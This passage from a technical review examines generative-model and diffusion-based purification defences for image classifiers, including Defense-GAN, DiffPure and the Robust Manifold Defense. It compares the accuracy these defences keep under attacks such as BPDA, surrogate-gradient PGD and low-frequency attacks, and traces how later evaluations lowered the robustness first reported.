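Athalye, Carlini and Wagner approximated the missing gradient. A purifier should return an image close to its input, so a small change in the input should cause roughly the same change in the output. Their attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), therefore runs the real defence to get a prediction, then computes the gradient as if the projection had returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial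 training alone.

The attack on Defense-GAN used MNIST because the defence had no results on CIFAR-10. The first step was to search the generator's latent codes for an image close to the test digit but with a different predicted label. The search succeeded every time, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the classifier without a defence. Because the generator can already produce these adversarial images, even a perfect projection could not repair them.

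The real Defense-GAN projects imperfectly. Its search ended at slightly different images, which the classifier usually got right, so this attack failed, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the principle behind the defence, perfect projection, gives 0% accuracy. The accuracy that remained in 2018 therefore depended on errors in the defence's search.

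In the 2019 version of their paper, Jalal and colleagues found images that are misclassified despite these errors. They too searched latent codes near the test image, but required the classifier to be wrong on average after random noise slightly shifted the generated image. The noise simulates the inexact projection. With the same distance limit as the 2018 attack, Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell to 3%.

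This figure is for the version of the defence that Athalye and colleagues had tested, which used 20,000 steps and 20 starts. With the original 200 steps and 10 starts, the accuracy was 5%. The results of a short search vary more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried several noise levels for each image. They concluded that projection alone doesn't protect a classifier, and then used a related search, over pairs of latent codes, for adversarial training.

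The distance limit in these tests is high. Both papers give it as about 0.005 per pixel, which is the $\ell_2$ distance divided by the 784 pixels. The limit on the $\ell_2$ distance itself is therefore about 4, far above the 1.5 that Jalal and colleagues use for their own classifier, and perhaps enough to turn a 3 into a real 8.

Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, object to latent-space attacks for this reason. They ran the attack of Jalal and colleagues on defences built from VAEs and show an altered digit, at a distance of 3.82, that looks like a different digit to a person. Some of the successful attacks on Defense-GAN may also have produced images that look like a different digit, in which case 3% understates its accuracy. But that wouldn't make the original figure of 98.8% correct, because even a single-step black-box attack contradicts it.

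### Holes in the latent space

In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) studied the general weakness of inversion-based defences, which classify an image by searching for its latent code. Their attack recovers the gradient that BPDA only approximates. After the defence finds $z^*$, the attack moves a few steps away from it and differentiates through the steps back. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is close to the true gradient, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through hundreds of steps.

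The comparison shows that BPDA itself can overestimate robustness. It relies on the projected image resembling the input, which it doesn't when the generator is weak. On MNIST with latent codes of 8 numbers, BPDA needed an average change of 11.60 to fool Defense-GAN, and the new attack needed 5.76. With 32 numbers, the figures were 7.13 and 5.57. These distances are twice what they would be on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, because Chen and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1. The tests were small, with 100 images and two classes per data set, such as threes and fives.

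Chen and colleagues then examined the images that the projection produced from attacked inputs. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class, rather than the ordinary digits the projection was meant to produce. A GAN's training makes typical random codes produce realistic images, but it does not guarantee this for every code that the search can reach. Chen and colleagues call the regions of latent space that produce unrealistic images "holes". They added a penalty to keep the search among typical codes, but the generator still produced unnatural images.

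An image can lie within the generator's range and still be off the data manifold, so projecting onto that range doesn't guarantee a natural image. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that Defense-GAN gave protection comparable to adversarial training in their experiments. Defense-GAN makes attacks harder, but far less than the first results suggested.

### Too weak or too precise

An ideal generator would reproduce every natural image and none of the altered images nearby. Real generators miss some natural images and reproduce some altered ones, and reducing one error often increases the other.

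If the generator is weak, projection can sharply lower accuracy on clean images, as it did on CIFAR-10. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) applied Defense-GAN to a classifier with 95% clean accuracy. After projection, the classifier got only 44% of clean images right, because the projected images had lost too much of the detail that identifies a cat or a truck. With the defence in place, an FGSM attack on the classifier lowered accuracy by just one more point, to 43%, but the defence was hardly useful because the classifier was already getting most clean images wrong.

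A more accurate search recovers more of both the clean and the adversarial detail. Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of search steps on MNIST, using 10 starts, and measured accuracy under black-box FGSM attacks.

| Steps per start | Clean accuracy | Under black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

With more steps, clean accuracy kept rising, but accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. Samangouei and colleagues explain that with too many steps, the reconstruction starts to include some of the adversarial noise. The fall was small, but this attack was not designed to exploit the projection.

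A more flexible generator brings the same risk. Chen and colleagues also attacked Analysis by Synthesis, a defence that trains a separate VAE for each class and picks the class whose VAE rebuilds the image best. When the latent codes grew from 8 to 32 numbers, the average change needed to fool it fell from 4.85 to 3.90. The VAE for threes could produce a good five only with the longer codes. In the extreme case, a generator that can produce every possible image would return every adversarial example unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the generator's power, for example by matching the length of the code to the number of ways the data really vary. Later work on purification replaced the GAN with a diffusion model.

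### Learned inversion

Lin and colleagues mainly propose InvGAN, which trains an encoder to estimate an image's latent code. The search then starts from this estimate and needs no random restarts. The encoder learns from generated images, whose correct codes are known. It is trained to recover these codes and to produce codes that lead to realistic reconstructions.

The starting point affects how well a reconstruction preserves the class. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a simpler GAN, direct gradient descent reached a lower squared error than InvGAN (0.03 against 0.08), but a classifier recognised only 44% of its reconstructions, compared with 59% of InvGAN's. The closest image in pixels therefore does not always preserve the class best.

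InvGAN used a better GAN and raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66%, from Defense-GAN's 44%. Its accuracy was 60% under FGSM at 8/255 and 58% under CW. But Lin and colleagues computed both attacks on the classifier alone before feeding the images to the defence, so neither attack accounted for the projection. They also ran an attack that took the encoder and generator into account, and accuracy under it was 61%. That attack used the encoder's first guess, whereas the defence refined that guess with up to 1,000 search steps. A similar mismatch had protected Defense-GAN from the first attack in 2018.

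Lin and colleagues tested BPDA on the two simpler data sets. Under attack, InvGAN's accuracy was 87% on MNIST and 71% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79% and 59% for Defense-GAN. The researchers gave no figures for CIFAR-10 or CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, because BPDA had changed those images heavily and visibly. They took this to mean that small changes rarely succeed against InvGAN. A BPDA attack limited to changes of 8/255 would have tested that directly.

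Defense-VAE, by Li and Ji (2019), drops the search and trains a VAE to turn adversarial images back into their clean originals. Morlock and Wang added training penalties that make the output easier to classify, or that cluster each class's latent codes around a centre, away from other classes. Under six attacks, apparently all computed on the classifier alone, Defense-VAE kept at least 96% accuracy on MNIST and their versions kept at least 98%.

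Under the latent-space attack of Jalal and colleagues, Defense-VAE's accuracy fell to 33.5% and that of the three new versions to between 27% and 33%. So separating the classes in latent space did not help against an attacker who searches that space. Morlock and Wang suspect that part of the drop comes from digits that really changed class, as in their example.

### Conditional inversion

Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, removed the separate classifier. They train a conditional GAN, whose generator $G(z, c)$ takes a class $c$ as well as a latent code. To label an image, the method searches for the closest 0, the closest 1 and so on, and picks the class that gives the best match:

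$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \min_z \big[\, \|G(z,c) - x\|_2 - \beta \log P(z) \,\big]$$

The second term, weighted by β, favours codes typical of the GAN's training. Without it, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.5% to 86.7%.

This design gives the attacker a usable gradient because the score depends directly on $x$. Once the search succeeds, a small change in the code no longer alters the score, so the attacker does not need to differentiate through the search. The attacker can treat each class's best match as fixed and move $x$ away from the true class's match and towards another class's match.

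The results look more credible than those for Defense-GAN because the attacks rank in the order one would expect without gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST with ε at 0.3, accuracy was 84.5% with no attack, 72–78% under black-box FGSM, 41.8% under white-box FGSM and 36.9% under the stronger PGD attack. On MNIST, the method kept 85.8% accuracy under white-box PGD.

Adversarial training did better in both cases, with 92.0% on MNIST and 71.7% on Fashion-MNIST, figures that Alirezaei and Tasdizen take from earlier work. They didn't try an attack that searches the latent codes. Their method is also slow because it searches separately for each class. With ten classes and ten starts per class, labelling one image takes 100 searches of 200 steps.

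## Does purification with diffusion models project better?

Defense-GAN was hardly usable on CIFAR-10 because its GAN reproduced even clean images badly. Diffusion models produce more realistic and varied images than GANs, and purification with them keeps clean accuracy near 90%. In 2022, the robust accuracy of diffusion purification also seemed higher than that of adversarial training. Other researchers then lowered this figure from 71% to 46% and traced much of the remaining robustness to random noise that the attacker could not predict.

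### DiffPure step by step

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model trained only on clean images. It first adds noise to the input $x_a$ up to a chosen time $t^*$, on a scale where 0 is the image itself and 1 is pure noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. DiffPure then runs the model's reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, and the process moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

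For most CIFAR-10 tests, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, $\alpha$ is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, and on that scale the attack limit of 8/255 is 0.063. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the attack limit.

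DiffPure adds noise to an image, then runs a reverse process to remove it. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, and the reverse process is meant to rebuild a natural image from what is left. This isn't projection in the strict sense, because DiffPure doesn't search for the nearest natural image.

### How much noise to add

With too little noise, the attack survives and the reverse process rebuilds it along with the image. With too much, the content goes as well, and a cat may come back as a dog. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move apart as noise accumulates, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They also bound the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat{x}$, with high probability:

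$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)} - 1}\; C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\, C_s$$

In this formula, $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants. The last two terms, which represent the error from adding noise, are zero without noise and grow with $t^*$. The first term stays at the full size of the attack, so the bound doesn't show that purification brings the image any closer to the clean one.

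In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise level $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell, peaking at $t^* = 0.075$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with a stronger attack. Clean accuracy again fell, but robust accuracy kept rising over the range tested, so the best noise level depends on the attack used to choose it.

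### From 71% to 46%

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the whole reverse process. Computing it directly means storing the internal results of dozens of runs of a large network, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process. Because the reverse process is random, they averaged the gradients from 20 runs of the process, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

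Under AutoAttack with these gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% with one classifier and 71.29% with a larger one. The best network of the smaller size that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24%.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the adjoint method because its gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver behind it. For the gradient only, they replaced the reverse process with a shorter "surrogate" that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the gradient fits in memory. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.60%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, later found a bug in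 the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. After they fixed it, AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD's but needed much more computation.

Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient by gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 random runs per step. Their comparison shows how DiffPure's measured accuracy fell:

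| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as if it returned its input | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | Shorter surrogate process | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, PGD | Exact | 45.83% |

The 51.13% here and the 46.84% in Lee and Kim's own paper probably come from different classifiers. Better gradients explain most of the last drop. Extra steps and samples explain little of it, since Lee and Kim had also run attacks with 200 steps and 20 samples. When Li and colleagues doubled the samples, accuracy was 45.64%, and when they doubled the steps, it was 46.16%.

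BPDA is the weakest attack in the table because it assumes that the purifier barely changes its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this assumption nearly holds for blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. When Lee and Kim attacked GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the input to guide the reverse process, its robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% with surrogate gradients.

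JEM, an energy-based classifier, went through a similar correction two years before DiffPure. It uses its classification scores to estimate how probable an image is, as well as its class, and can move an input a few noisy steps towards more probable images before labelling it. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.6%, but Croce and Hein measured only 9.92% with AutoAttack in 2020. DiffPure held up better, but AutoAttack was one of the tests that overestimated its robustness.

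### What the randomness contributes

Nie and colleagues had already noticed that robustness depends on randomness. When they replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

Liu and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the noise from the purification. In an ordinary white-box test, the attacker knows all the weights but not the random numbers that the defence will draw. Liu and colleagues revealed those numbers in stages, for a smaller version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

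| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| Noise added during the reverse process | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The defence adds the same amount of noise in every row. If the noise worked mainly by obscuring the adversarial perturbation, knowing its exact values shouldn't help the attacker much. A second version, which adds noise only at the start and then runs a deterministic reverse process, lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the starting noise.

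Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, independently found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. It fell to 23.7% when they used the same random seed for the attack and the test. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA.

They also explain that EOT doesn't solve the problem because it targets the purifier's average behaviour over many draws of noise, and the defender never runs that average. Each draw turns the purifier into a slightly different function, with its own most damaging direction. The best perturbations for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. A perturbation computed by averaging over many draws had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for the draw used in the test.

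Yuezhang and Wei call this gradient masking. But it differs from the masking in Defense-GAN, where better attacks found perturbations that worked against the defence as its designers would deploy it. Here the attack behind the 23.7% figure works against one particular draw of noise and may well fail against the next. In another test, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise to attack at once, and the resulting perturbation raised the loss far less than one aimed at a single set. Fresh, secret noise makes a single attempt less likely to succeed, but the known-seed figure better measures what the purifier itself contributes. It is also the relevant figure if the attacker can learn or predict the seed.

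### Repeated attempts

Secret noise helps less if the attacker can submit the same image again. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that tests with a single purification understate this risk. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications. The defence will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

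*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) tested this after correcting errors in earlier researchers' gradient code. One error was a rounding problem that made the diffusion model run at slightly different times in the forward and backward calculations. With a single purification of the final image and only 10 attack steps, they measured 48.05% for DiffPure.

They present this as a fall from the 62.11% that Liu and colleagues reported. But that figure is for a retrained version of DiffPure. For the original, Liu and colleagues reported 55.96%, or 48.93% under a longer attack. So three groups with separate code have measured between 46% and 49% for a single purification.

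Kassis and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which the attack purifies the image ten times at every step and succeeds if any result fools the classifier. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 17.19%. The test is harsh because the attack can run for up to 100 steps, with ten tries at each. They also tested a better defence, which purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, so that an occasional bad purification doesn't decide the result. Its accuracy was 39.45%. Both figures come from 256 images.

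The same tests found no clear advantage in two attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds extra losses at intermediate purification steps, and DiffHammer concentrates on the random runs that seem vulnerable. With correct gradients, DiffAttack also left 39.45% of images correctly classified under majority vote, and DiffHammer left 38.28%, a difference of three images. On GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the standard attack. Attackers seem to gain more from an accurate gradient than from a special loss.

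MimicDiffusion shows how much a missing gradient can inflate measured robustness. This purifier builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process, and its designers reported more than 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default, so the original attack had no useful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradient, accuracy fell to 25.78% by majority vote with one classifier and 27.73% with another.

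### Smooth changes

Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, much as random noise does. Kassis and colleagues suspected that the purifier's noise easily masks such changes, so they designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over many pixels. It passes the image through a chain of blurring filters with separate weights for every pixel, and optimizes those weights to fool the purified classifier. Against this low-frequency attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 0% on ImageNet.

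These figures aren't comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. Instead, it keeps the image within a threshold on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. Kassis and colleagues took the threshold from earlier work, which found changes of that size hard to notice. The 3% figure shows that DiffPure fails under a different threat model, but it doesn't show that its accuracy at 8/255 is close to zero.

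*TARO* (2026) applies the same attack to two other diffusion purifiers, one of which removes all the noise in a single step. Both fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper argues that smooth changes resemble the variation in natural images, so a model of natural images is unlikely to remove them. It reports that its own purifier, TARO, remained substantially more robust.

### Does the image return to the manifold?

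Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had written that their purified images matched the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack moved images an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased the distance to 3.64. The largest change to any pixel value grew about tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.316, and a standard index of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened on ImageNet, with other attacks and with random noise in place of an attack. DiffPure makes a much larger change than the attacker's rather than undoing it, but usually leaves the class intact.

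This rules out a return to the original image, but the purified image could still be on the manifold, as a different natural picture of the same cat. Yuezhang and Wei also tested this, using a common measure of the distance between two collections of images. Purification brought the attacked images, as a collection, closer to the clean ones. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance didn't reliably come with higher robust accuracy.

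A different quantity predicted robustness much better. With the random seed fixed, the purifier sends a clean image $x_0$ to some point $f(x_0)$, which Yuezhang and Wei call the anchor, and it sends slightly altered versions of $x_0$ to points nearby. They define the compression rate for a change η as

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f(x_0 + \eta) - f(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

A rate of 0.25 means the purifier shrinks the difference between the clean and the altered image to a quarter of its original size. The next table gives the average rate for random changes and the accuracy when the attacker knows the seed. Adding noise for 100 steps corresponds to $t^* = 0.1$.

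| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy, seed known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Yuezhang and Wei could predict these accuracies without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a change the bare classifier tolerates on each image, then calculated how many images would survive an attack shrunk by the compression rate. For 100 steps, they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For a version with a deterministic reverse process, the prediction was 10.6% and the measured accuracy was 10.9%.

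The compression comes almost entirely from the reverse process. The forward step shrinks differences only to about 0.90 of their original size. A purifier that skipped the forward noise and ran only the reverse process was even more robust with a known seed, at 34.9%. This result is hard to reconcile with the original idea that noise removes the attack.

The reverse process also treats directions differently, and this is where the manifold comes in. Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_i^2$ in direction $i$. One step of size $h$ towards higher probability then multiplies a change in that direction by

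$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

With a step size of 0.01, one step leaves 99% of a change along a manifold direction with variance 1, but only half of a change in an off-manifold direction with variance 0.02. After five steps, 95% of the first change remains but only 3% of the second. Yuezhang and Wei found a similar pattern in real diffusion models. A random change shrank at the fast off-manifold rate at first, then moved towards the slow on-manifold rate as its off-manifold part disappeared.

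A diffusion purifier therefore does something like incomplete projection, around the wrong point. It squeezes off-manifold differences towards an anchor that the random seed determines, and leaves on-manifold differences mostly unchanged. A quarter of the attacker's change may still be enough to fool an ordinary classifier, which has almost no tolerance of its own. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a compatible conclusion from maps of how purifiers respond to changes in different parts of an image. Purification rarely reversed the change, and more often smoothed it or turned it in a consistent direction.

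### Training the purifier on attacks

If the reverse process wasn't built to remove attacks, one remedy is to train it to do so. Li and colleagues argue that clean and attacked images remain different even after DiffPure adds its noise, while the reverse process has only learned to start from noisy clean images. Their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model, ADBM, learns a path from the noisy attacked image to the clean one. Let $x_t^a$ be the attacked image after $t$ steps of noise, and $\epsilon_a$ the attacker's change. The path is

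$$x_t^d = x_t^a - k_t\, \epsilon_a$$

The weight $k_t$ is 0 at the noisy end, so the path starts from the image the defender has. It rises to 1 at the other end, where the attacker's change is gone. The network learns to predict the Gaussian noise plus a scaled copy of the attacker's change, so Li and colleagues can fine-tune an existing diffusion model. Under their own attack, ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's, at similar clean accuracy.

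Liu and colleagues propose a related method, Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT). It finds perturbations that fool a classifier after a one-step purification, reshapes them to look more like Gaussian noise, and trains the diffusion model to remove them. Against a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 samples, ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.93% to 55.76%. Accuracy also rose when the attacker knew all the noise, so the gain doesn't come only from randomness. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 35.31% to 35.83%.

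Both methods give up part of DiffPure's appeal, which was that it required no adversarial examples and no assumptions about the attack.

### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that common attacks concentrate their changes in high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Its purifier splits the input's spectrum into bands and adds more noise to those with a low average magnitude $M_i$, using weights close to $1/M_i^\gamma$. During the reverse process, it copies the input's low-frequency magnitudes into the result to preserve the content.

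With a large CLIP model as the classifier, the reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.14% on clean images, 92.19% under AutoAttack and 91.02% under PGD with EOT. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Huang and colleagues ran PGD for only 10 steps with 10 samples, and used the standard version of AutoAttack, which isn't designed for randomised defences. In the same table, plain DiffPure scores 85.55% under PGD, compared with 45.83% in Li and colleagues' tests. The classifiers differ, but this CLIP model scored only 2.15% without a defence, so the difference in classifiers is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

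BPDA also lowered accuracy further than PGD did, to 88.67%, even though its gradient is cruder and poorly suited to diffusion purifiers. This is another sign that the PGD attack was weak. MANI-Pure deliberately keeps the low frequencies of its input, so a low-frequency attack like that of Kassis and colleagues would be an obvious test.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, respond directly to the findings about randomness. Their purifier moves the input to a nearby image that survives noise well. To score a candidate image $x$, it adds noise, estimates the clean image from the noisy one, and measures how far the estimate is from $x$:

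$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\| x - \mathbb{E}[X \mid x + \sigma \Xi] \big\|^2$$

Here Ξ is random noise, σ is its size, and the inner expectation is the denoiser's best estimate. The purifier searches within a fixed distance of the input for an image with a low score. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small σ, this search leads towards local peaks of the data's probability density. A learned denoiser's errors create false minima, so they look for an image whose neighbours also have low scores.

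This method is closer to Defense-GAN than to DiffPure because it searches for a nearby natural image instead of regenerating the input from noise. Hoang and colleagues fix the noise samples in advance, so the purifier always gives the same output for the same input, and they give those samples to the attacker. They report significant gains over earlier purifiers in this setting, which corresponds to the known-seed tests that reduced the smaller version of DiffPure to 16.80%.

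A deterministic purifier can't benefit from lucky random draws, and an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image. But the attacker still has to compute a gradient through an iterative search, and Defense-GAN first looked strong because the gradient computed through such a search was inaccurate.

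## How does the Robust Manifold Defense train on the manifold?

Purifiers use a model of natural images at test time to clean each input before classification. Jalal and colleagues instead use their model, a generator, during training to find pairs of realistic images that are close together but get different labels. They then train the classifier to label both images the same way. On MNIST, the trained classifier takes images directly, with no search for a latent code, so an attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way.

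The Robust Manifold Defense changed its method between versions. *BreakDat*, a May 2018 course project by Prakash, Fernandes and Lau, reproduced an earlier version, a projection defence that put Invert-and-Classify in front of an ordinary classifier. In the 2019 revision, Jalal and colleagues kept Invert-and-Classify only as a target for attack. They built an attack against it, which also broke Defense-GAN, and used that attack as their new way to train.

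### The search for pairs

Ordinary adversarial training starts from a labelled image, but the pair search has no starting image. It looks for two latent codes, $z$ and $z'$, that solve

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; L\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le d$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities the classifier assigns to the two images, so it is large when the two predictions differ. The search does not require true labels. It might return two nearly identical digits with an almost closed top, one classified as a 4 and the other as a 9.

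The search enforces the limit by penalizing pairs that are more than $d$ apart. It alternates between gradient steps on the two codes and steps on the penalty's weight, which rises while the pair is over the limit.

Jalal and colleagues call this the "overpowered attack". The pair search chooses both codes freely, whereas a real attacker has to start from a given natural image and accept whatever code the projection finds. They expect two benefits for training. The search covers far fewer dimensions than a search over pixels, so it should find damaging examples more reliably. With the 20-number codes that Prakash and colleagues used, a pair has 40 numbers, compared with 784 pixels. The search also isn't limited to the neighbourhoods of the training images. Without a generator, searching over pairs would be pointless, because almost any two arrays of pixels look like noise.

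### How far apart may the two images be?

The limit $d$ should be large enough to cover every attack the threat model allows. Suppose a real image $x$ lies within η of the generator's range, and an attacker moves it by at most ε to $x'$. Let $G(z)$ be the projection of $x$ and $G(z')$ the projection of $x'$.

The distance from $x$ to $G(z)$ is at most η. The distance from $x'$ to $G(z)$ is then at most η + ε, because one can go from $x'$ to $x$ and on to $G(z)$. Since $G(z')$ is the closest generated image to $x'$, it can't be further from $x'$ than $G(z)$ is. The triangle inequality then gives

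$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le \underbrace{\|G(z)-x\|}_{\le\, \eta} + \underbrace{\|x-x'\|}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x'-G(z')\|}_{\le\, \eta+\varepsilon} \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon$$

With η = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, the three parts are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, so the limit is 4.0. Invert-and-Classify uses η as its rejection threshold, which caps the last part at 0.5 and lowers the limit for this defence to 2η + ε, or 2.5.

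A poor generator makes the imagined attacker too strong, because each unit of η adds two units to the limit. If real digits lay 2.0 from the nearest generated image, the limit would be 7.0. Turning a 3 into an 8 might take a change of only about 3.5, so the search could return a genuine 3 and a genuine 8, and training would push the classifier to give them the same label. A perfect generator would have a limit of 3.0, which is too small for this change, but an η of only 0.5 would raise the limit to 4.0 and allow it. Jalal and colleagues accept that an overly strong attacker could make the classifier too defensive and reduce its robustness on real images.

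The Robust Manifold Defense also argues that protecting the classifier against generated pairs is enough to protect it around real images. This holds if the classifier only receives projections. But the argument relies on the triangle inequality, which bounds the distances between images and doesn't determine how a classifier labels them. A classifier that receives $x'$ directly could label it an 8 while labelling both $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ a 3. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on latent attacks alone gave no protection against pixel attacks. A defence without a projection step therefore has to train on pixel attacks as well as generated pairs.

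### The objective and the MNIST recipe

The full objective combines the pair search with ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le 2\eta+2\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)), f_\theta(G(z'))\big) \; + \; (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The mixing weight μ, between 0 and 1, balances agreement on generated pairs against accuracy on the $N$ labelled training images. Agreement alone would be a useless goal, since a classifier that labels every image a 3 gives the same label to both images in every pair.

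The MNIST experiment follows this formula only loosely. Jalal and colleagues began with 200 epochs of PGD adversarial training, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The attacker could change each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 1.5, in 40 steps of 0.075. They then repeated a short cycle:

1. Run the pair search for 500 updates to find a batch of 50 pairs.
2. Take a single gradient step to reduce the classifier's disagreement on these pairs, with a weight of 0.01.
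3. Run five more epochs of PGD adversarial training.

The final classifier was produced after about ten cycles. The generator was the decoder of a VAE trained on the same 55,000 images as the classifier. Another 5,000 images were used to choose the version with the highest robust accuracy.

The generated pairs account for only about ten weight updates during fifty epochs of ordinary adversarial training. Jalal and colleagues hypothesize that the effect is related to overfitting. Their PGD-trained classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but its robust accuracy on test images levelled off at about 90% after 10 to 20 epochs. The pairs, which don't come from the training images, may move the classifier out of this state so that further PGD training reaches a better one. Testing this would require replacing the pairs with small random changes to the weights, a comparison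 they don't report.

Running the pair search too often produced more pairs but could make the classifier overfit to flaws found only in the generated images and end up guessing at random. The Robust Manifold Defense tested intervals of three, five and eight epochs between searches, and five worked best.

### The MNIST results

Jalal and colleagues compared their classifier with PGD training and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. All three classifiers were trained with the limit of 1.5. The table gives robust accuracy on the MNIST test images.

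| White-box attack | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| PGD, limit 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| PGD, limit 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
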